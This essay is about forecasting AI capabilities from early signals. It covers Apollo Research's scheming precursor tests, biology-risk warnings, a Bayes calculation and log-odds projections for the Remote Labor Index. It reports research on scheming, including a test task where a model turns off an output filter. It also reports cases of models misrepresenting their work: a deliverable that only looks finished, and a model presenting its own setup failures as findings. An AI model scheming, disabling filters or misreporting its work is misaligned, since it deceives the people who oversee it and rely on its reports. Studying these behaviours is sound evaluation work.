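Many safety teams rely on precursor tests for advance warning of a dangerous skill. These tests measure a simpler skill that should appear first. In *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025), Apollo Research checks whether its own precursor tests would have given that warning.

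In May 2024 Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, built precursor tests for scheming, the danger that an AI system will secretly work against its developers or users to pursue a different goal. The tests covered reasoning about oneself and keeping track of what another person knows, two skills that Apollo expected scheming to require. In one task that tests reasoning about oneself, a model has to write an email containing a certain word, notice that a filter is removing the word from its output, and turn the filter off. In one task that tests keeping track of what others know, the model orders supplies for a party where the parents will learn their baby's sex, and has to delete the emails that would spoil the surprise.

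In December 2024, Apollo Research published tests of scheming itself, which it could compare with its results on the precursors. It ran each of 22 models 100 times on every test. Each test had an easy, a medium and a hard version, which differed in how many hints the model received.

The precursors predicted scheming poorly, with low to medium predictive power depending on the analysis. The easy versions were somewhat useful, while the hard ones were neutral or misleading. Apollo Research also looked for a pair of thresholds, one for precursor scores and one for scheming scores, that would give warning because no model could cross the second without first crossing the first. Some pairs rarely missed a model, but often only because they were almost trivially satisfied. Many of the pairs that would have been useful missed some models.

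The hard precursor tests failed because each tended to depend on a single unexpected insight, such as the model suspecting that something is changing its output. Even very capable models often scored zero, including some that did well on the hard scheming tests, so a safety team would have been wrong to take those zeros as reassurance.

Differences in models' inclination to scheme may also have weakened the link. Apollo Research says its scheming tests measure propensity as well as capability, so no test of skill alone could fully predict the results. Scores on the precursor tests correlated strongly with models' general ability (0.82), but scores on the scheming tests correlated only weakly with it (0.41, not statistically significant).

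This is one small set of tests, and Apollo Research describes the analysis as less rigorous than a published paper. Apollo could also use hindsight to look for whichever comparison worked best, so a team forecasting in advance would have done worse. Apollo recommends testing the dangerous skill directly wherever possible.

### The biology warnings of 2025

In early 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested a dangerous skill fairly directly, and both warned that their models might soon give real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. In February, Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet said there was a substantial chance that the next model would need stricter safeguards. The same month, OpenAI's system card for deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, said the company's models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI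 expected them to cross that threshold soon.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May with stricter safeguards. OpenAI's next major model, o3, stayed below the company's "high" threshold in April, but in July OpenAI began treating ChatGPT agent as high-risk in biology. Anthropic's warning came true with its next major release, and OpenAI's came true within five months.

Strictly speaking, the companies correctly forecast their own decisions. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it had not established that the model had done so. OpenAI likewise called its decision a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Each company issued the warning, ran the tests and judged the result itself. Epoch AI thinks that a later model, GPT-5.2, did meet OpenAI's original definition of high risk, which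 included meaningfully helping people with only basic training.

Outsiders in the December 2024 survey gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high during 2025, which it did. They did better on cybersecurity and on models' ability to act on their own, giving 60% and 65% chances to increases that also happened. Many correctly doubted that models would invent truly new threats, but they underestimated how much a model could help a non-expert with known ones.

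The developers may have done better partly because they knew more. They had unpublished test results and possibly early versions of the next model. Anthropic may have had the same advantage when it warned about exploits in March 2026. Each of the three warnings came from a developer that was tracking the dangerous skill itself, or something close to it, and looking only a few months ahead. Three successes can't establish how reliable such warnings are, because nobody has published a count of the warnings that did not come true.

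## How much weight should a forecaster give an early hint?

Early hints in general are hard to weigh because the count of failed ones is missing. A forecaster who can list twenty hints that came true also needs to know how many did not, and several kinds of selection hide that number.

### Why hints look more reliable than they are

People mostly retell the hints that came true. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models had gone from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. They would probably not have reported on a game that models still struggled with after six months.

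Designers also tend to build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a new benchmark that covers fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading. It deliberately leaves out government and real estate, because its designers want to track the fields where the best models will matter most. That aim is sensible, but mastery will probably follow early hints on such a benchmark more often than hints in the fields it omits.

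Developers train on what benchmarks measure. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare this to teaching a high school student to the SAT. They add that benchmarks often cover only work that is easy to grade. Developers do no such training on an obscure task that is hard to grade, even if a model has shown an early hint of skill at it.

Selection can also make mastery look rarer than it is, when designers remove tasks that models have mastered. Hong and her co-authors, for example, dropped a basic chart-making task from their test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try.

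### A Bayes calculation

Suppose models don't yet have 100 skills, and 30 of these will reach majority success within two years. Suppose also that early hints appear for 80% of those 30 skills and 40% of the other 70.

| | Early hint | No hint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches majority success in two years | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Doesn't | 28 | 42 | 70 |
| Total | 52 | 48 | 100 |

Of the 52 skills with a hint, 24 succeed, so a hint raises the forecast from 30% to 46%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in odds:

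$$\frac{30}{70}\times\frac{0.8}{0.4}=\frac{6}{7}.$$

The second fraction measures how informative the hint is. If hints appeared equally often before successes and failures, the fraction would be 1 and the forecast wouldn't change.

Suppose people remember every success but only a quarter of the failures that began with a hint. A forecaster working from memory would count 24 successes and 7 failures and conclude that a hint means a 77% chance of success.

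After the same hint, reliable mastery is much less likely than majority success. If 5 of the 100 skills reach 95% in two years, and all five showed a hint, the chance of mastery after a hint is 5 in 52, or just under 10%. Of the 48 skills without a hint, 6 still reach majority success, so a missing hint doesn't rule it out.

All of these inputs are invented because there seems to be no published base rate to use instead. Of the six benchmarks that earlier met a fixed rule for low starting scores, four had scores pass 50% within 22 months. But six is a small sample, and their designers chose them with AI progress in mind.

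### A procedure

A forecaster can do better than a base rate once there are scores from more than one model.

1. Confirm that the hint is real, using fresh tasks, repeated runs and a stronger setup.
2. Convert the score to log-odds, along with both ends of its confidence interval.
3. Estimate the pace from at least two model generations, tested as similarly as possible. If the scores are too close to zero, partial credit or side-by-side comparisons may show which models are improving.
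4. Project separately to 50%, 80% and 95%.
5. Ask whether the work will become easier to check, and whether developers will start training on it. A pace measured on the task itself already reflects past conditions, so adjust only for changes.
6. Allow for one change of method in either direction, by repeating the projection at double and half the pace.

If the current success rate is $p$ and the pace is $v$ log-odds units a month, the number of months until the rate reaches $q$ is

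$$t_q=\frac{1}{v}\left(\ln\frac{q}{1-q}-\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

The factor of two in the last step is a judgment, based partly on the two- to threefold speed-up that Epoch AI found when reasoning models arrived. Another new method could bring a similar speed-up, and progress could slow by as much if the gains from reasoning models run out.

### The Remote Labor Index

The early hint from the *Remote Labor Index* passes the first step fairly well. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought past work from freelancers and assembled 240 projects, half of which had taken a professional more than 11.5 hours. AI agents get the client's brief and files, and three human raters judge each result by majority vote.

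The best agent, Manus, succeeded on six projects (2.5%), and five others succeeded on two to five each. These successes were probably genuine, because nobody produces an acceptable animation or 3D model by guessing, and the team kept 230 of the projects private. But the score may have been too low, because the first agents had a one-hour limit and lacked much of the relevant software (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*).

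The best scores since then come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and, for the last two rows, from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Model | Date | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | −3.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.2% | −3.13 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | −1.67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 21.3% | −1.31 |
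| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | −0.35 |

Import AI (2026) reported the July score as 16.1%. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 of its 240 projects. Counting the other 22 as failures would have given 14.6%. Neither score would change the forecast much.

The score rose by 3.3 log-odds units in the about 12.5 months from October 2025 to November 2026, or 0.265 a month. At that pace it would pass 50% in December 2026, and even at half that pace it would do so by the end of January 2027. The dates for passing higher levels depend much more on the pace.

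| Score | Double the pace | Same pace | Half the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | February 2027 | May 2027 | December 2027 |
| 95% | May 2027 | November 2027 | December 2028 |
| 99% | August 2027 | May 2028 | December 2029 |

Six successes are too few to estimate the starting point precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the first score runs from about 0.9% to 5.4%. Starting from the two ends of that interval instead of 2.5% gives central dates of August 2027 and March 2028 for reaching a score of 95%.

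Better testing also accounts for some of the rise. By July, the Center for AI Safety was giving models up to 24 hours per project, professional software, and a second agent that criticized the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The center spent up to \$50 per project on most models and up to \$150 on Fable 5. But the score rose by another 1.3 units over the next four months, slightly faster than its average for the whole period. If Anthropic's November tests used a similar setup, better testing can't explain most of the recent progress.

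Progress was uneven between releases. Anthropic lists Fable 5.1 at 17.9%, only 0.15 units above Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 is 1.17 units above Fable 5.1. A forecaster who compared only the first two would have expected almost no progress. The latest jump also depends on Fable 5.2 alone, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored only 20.8%. Leaving out Fable 5.2 and extending the line through Opus 5.5 delays the projected date for a 95% score to about spring 2028.

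The earlier scores provide a rough test of the method:

- In February 2026, a line in log-odds through the first two scores would have forecast about 14% for November.
- In July, a line through the first score and Fable 5's would have forecast about 34%.
- A July forecast that extended the gain in percentage points would have given about 23%.

The actual score was 41.3%. July's log-odds forecast was useful, but the February forecast was far too low. It relied on a difference of four projects (10 successes instead of 6), which could easily have been chance. This is one benchmark examined in hindsight, so it is better as an illustration of the method than as evidence that the method works.

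### Adjusting for grading and training

People still have to grade this work, which makes it expensive to train on. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it on older models, but the judge accepted far too many projects from two newer ones. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human raters accepted 6.3%. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%.

In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom, made with an image generator, and a crude 3D model that didn't match it. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice the mismatch. A developer who used in training a judge that didn't open the file would risk rewarding work that only looks finished.

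On the other hand, Anthropic now includes the index in its launch results, so developers have a reason to train models on similar projects. Keeping the test projects private prevents models from memorizing the answers, but it doesn't prevent this training, which could raise the score faster than it improves freelance work in general. It is hard to say which effect is larger, so the unchanged pace is a reasonable central forecast for the index.

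### What could break the projection

The benchmark may have a ceiling below 95%. Thirteen faulty projects would be enough to keep a model from scoring 95%, even if it did everything else perfectly. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page marks the benchmark "Not enough info." Mantell and Stewart report that of the eight benchmarks in Epoch AI's October reviews, one passed, three were flawed and four lacked enough information for a verdict.

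Grading could limit scores even if every project is sound. Raters compare the AI's work with one professional's, and a second professional of equal skill might not match the first on 95% of projects. Mazeika and colleagues found that raters agreed 94.4% of the time, but they were rejecting almost everything. Two raters who each accepted 3% of the work at random would agree about as often. The researchers expect agreement to fall as AI work gets more complex.

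The remaining projects may also be harder than a single S-curve implies. Manus's six successes were together worth \$1,720, or 1.2% of all the projects' value, so it succeeded mostly on cheap ones. In the 2025 tests, about 18% of deliverables had corrupted files and 36% were incomplete. A critic that opens the files can catch many of these faults. Poor quality, which affected 46%, is probably harder to fix.

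The time a job takes a person doesn't show whether it is still too hard for models. The Center for AI Safety found that models were no less successful on longer projects. In July, they still couldn't do some jobs that are quick for people, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, but they finished some longer coding and digital art jobs in minutes. METR's time horizons therefore can't provide the missing forecast for this benchmark.

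Progress could also be faster than even the "double" column projects if AI speeds up AI research. The scores so far don't rule this out.

A score of 95% would not mean that AI could do 95% of remote work, because the benchmark leaves out projects that require talking to the client or working in a team. Brand and Burnham expect high scores on such benchmarks to shift people toward delegating work and checking it, because the test projects are much more self-contained than most jobs.

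### When there is no pace to estimate

The procedure does not work for the kind of judgment Epoch AI needs from its staff. Hong and colleagues gave six models 11 tasks from their own organization, including graphic design and planning research. The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but a person who submitted the same work would have had every task rejected or sent back.

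The 65% is a share of requirements, not a success rate, so putting it on the log-odds scale would give a meaningless date. The missing requirements may also be the hardest ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

Hong reports that in November, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short of the employee standard. A model that succeeds on none of 11 tasks could have a true success rate anywhere from zero to about 24%, so two scores of zero don't show how fast models are improving. METR's evaluation-design task has the same problem, because the grades rose but METR found no useful designs.

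A forecaster can still borrow a rate of improvement from other work, but the forecast would have to cover a very wide range. Going from a true success rate of 2% to 50% would take 15 months at the pace of the Remote Labor Index, but about 11 years at the pace of the MIT study of written work. Extra calculation can't narrow that range, so the next useful step is to collect more graded attempts.

### How far to trust a trend

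In March 2025, days before he joined Anthropic, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini argued for wide margins of error in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (Carlini, 2025). He wrote that within three to five years, models might outperform experts at most or all economically useful mental work, or they might have become cheaper and somewhat better without any fundamental change. Neither outcome would surprise him. He expected something in between but thought it a mistake to rule out either.

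His example of a trend that ended is the American space program. NASA's share of the federal budget grew tenfold in three years and fourfold in the next four, and someone extending that trend in the 1960s could reasonably have expected a moon base. The share then fell by half within five years. AI progress also depends on rapidly growing spending, which investors could stop for reasons that would not show up in any benchmark.

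But Carlini also gives a good argument for trusting trends. Physics explains why a taller tower can't reach the moon, but nobody has found a comparable law limiting language models. He suspected some limit existed, but admitted that he had no idea what it was and that he had badly underestimated these models between 2018 and 2021. He wondered whether someone who expects a trend to stop should have to explain why, if the trend has held while computing power grew a millionfold.

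To test how well trends predict later scores, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and measured their errors on later models, mainly over the following six months. On the three measures where progress sped up, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so we can't tell from the data what happens further ahead.

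That is a reason to center a forecast on the trend and use Carlini's caution to decide how wide to make its range, widening it for more distant dates. Since he wrote, progress has been much closer to his fast scenario, and individual forecasters have rarely beaten simple extrapolation. For the Remote Labor Index, reasonable odds are about 90% that the best score passes 50% by mid-2027, 70% that it passes 80% by the end of 2027, and 40% that it reaches 95% by the end of 2028. These odds are judgments, and the last is low mainly because of the possible ceiling on scores.

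### Preparing for harm and promising a product

Two people who agree on the odds can still be right to act differently, because their costs and potential losses differ. Someone who can spend $C$ to prevent a loss of $L$ should do so when the chance of the loss is above $C/L$. If safeguards cost \$1 million and would prevent \$50 million of damage, they are worth buying when the chance of that damage is above 2%.

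A company should promise a product only when the chance that the model will work is above $D/(G+D)$, where $G$ is what the company gains if the model works and $D$ is what it loses if the model doesn't. With \$1 million to gain and \$4 million to lose in refunds and departing customers, the chance must be above 80%.

In the invented population of 100 skills, a skill that showed a hint had a 46% chance of majority success and at most a 10% chance of reliable mastery. Both chances are too low to justify the promise, but either is more than enough to justify the safeguards, especially since an attacker who can keep trying needs only occasional success.

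By this arithmetic, the safety team should prepare even without a hint, since 12.5% of skills without one also reached majority success. It can't prepare for everything, though, and 28 of the 52 hints weren't followed by majority success within two years. A sensible compromise is to start with steps that take little effort at the first hint, such as testing the dangerous skill directly and drafting a response, and to begin more demanding work when results from a second model show fast progress. Waiting for that second model can be too late if the skill improves sharply in a single release, as it did on Anthropic's Firefox test.

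Different users should plan around different ends of the same forecast. An agency planning help for freelancers who might lose work should be ready for a score of 80% on the Remote Labor Index in February 2027, the forecast date if progress runs at double the pace. A company that wants to sell finished projects without human review should plan on 95% no earlier than December 2028, and then test the model on its own clients' work before promising anything.
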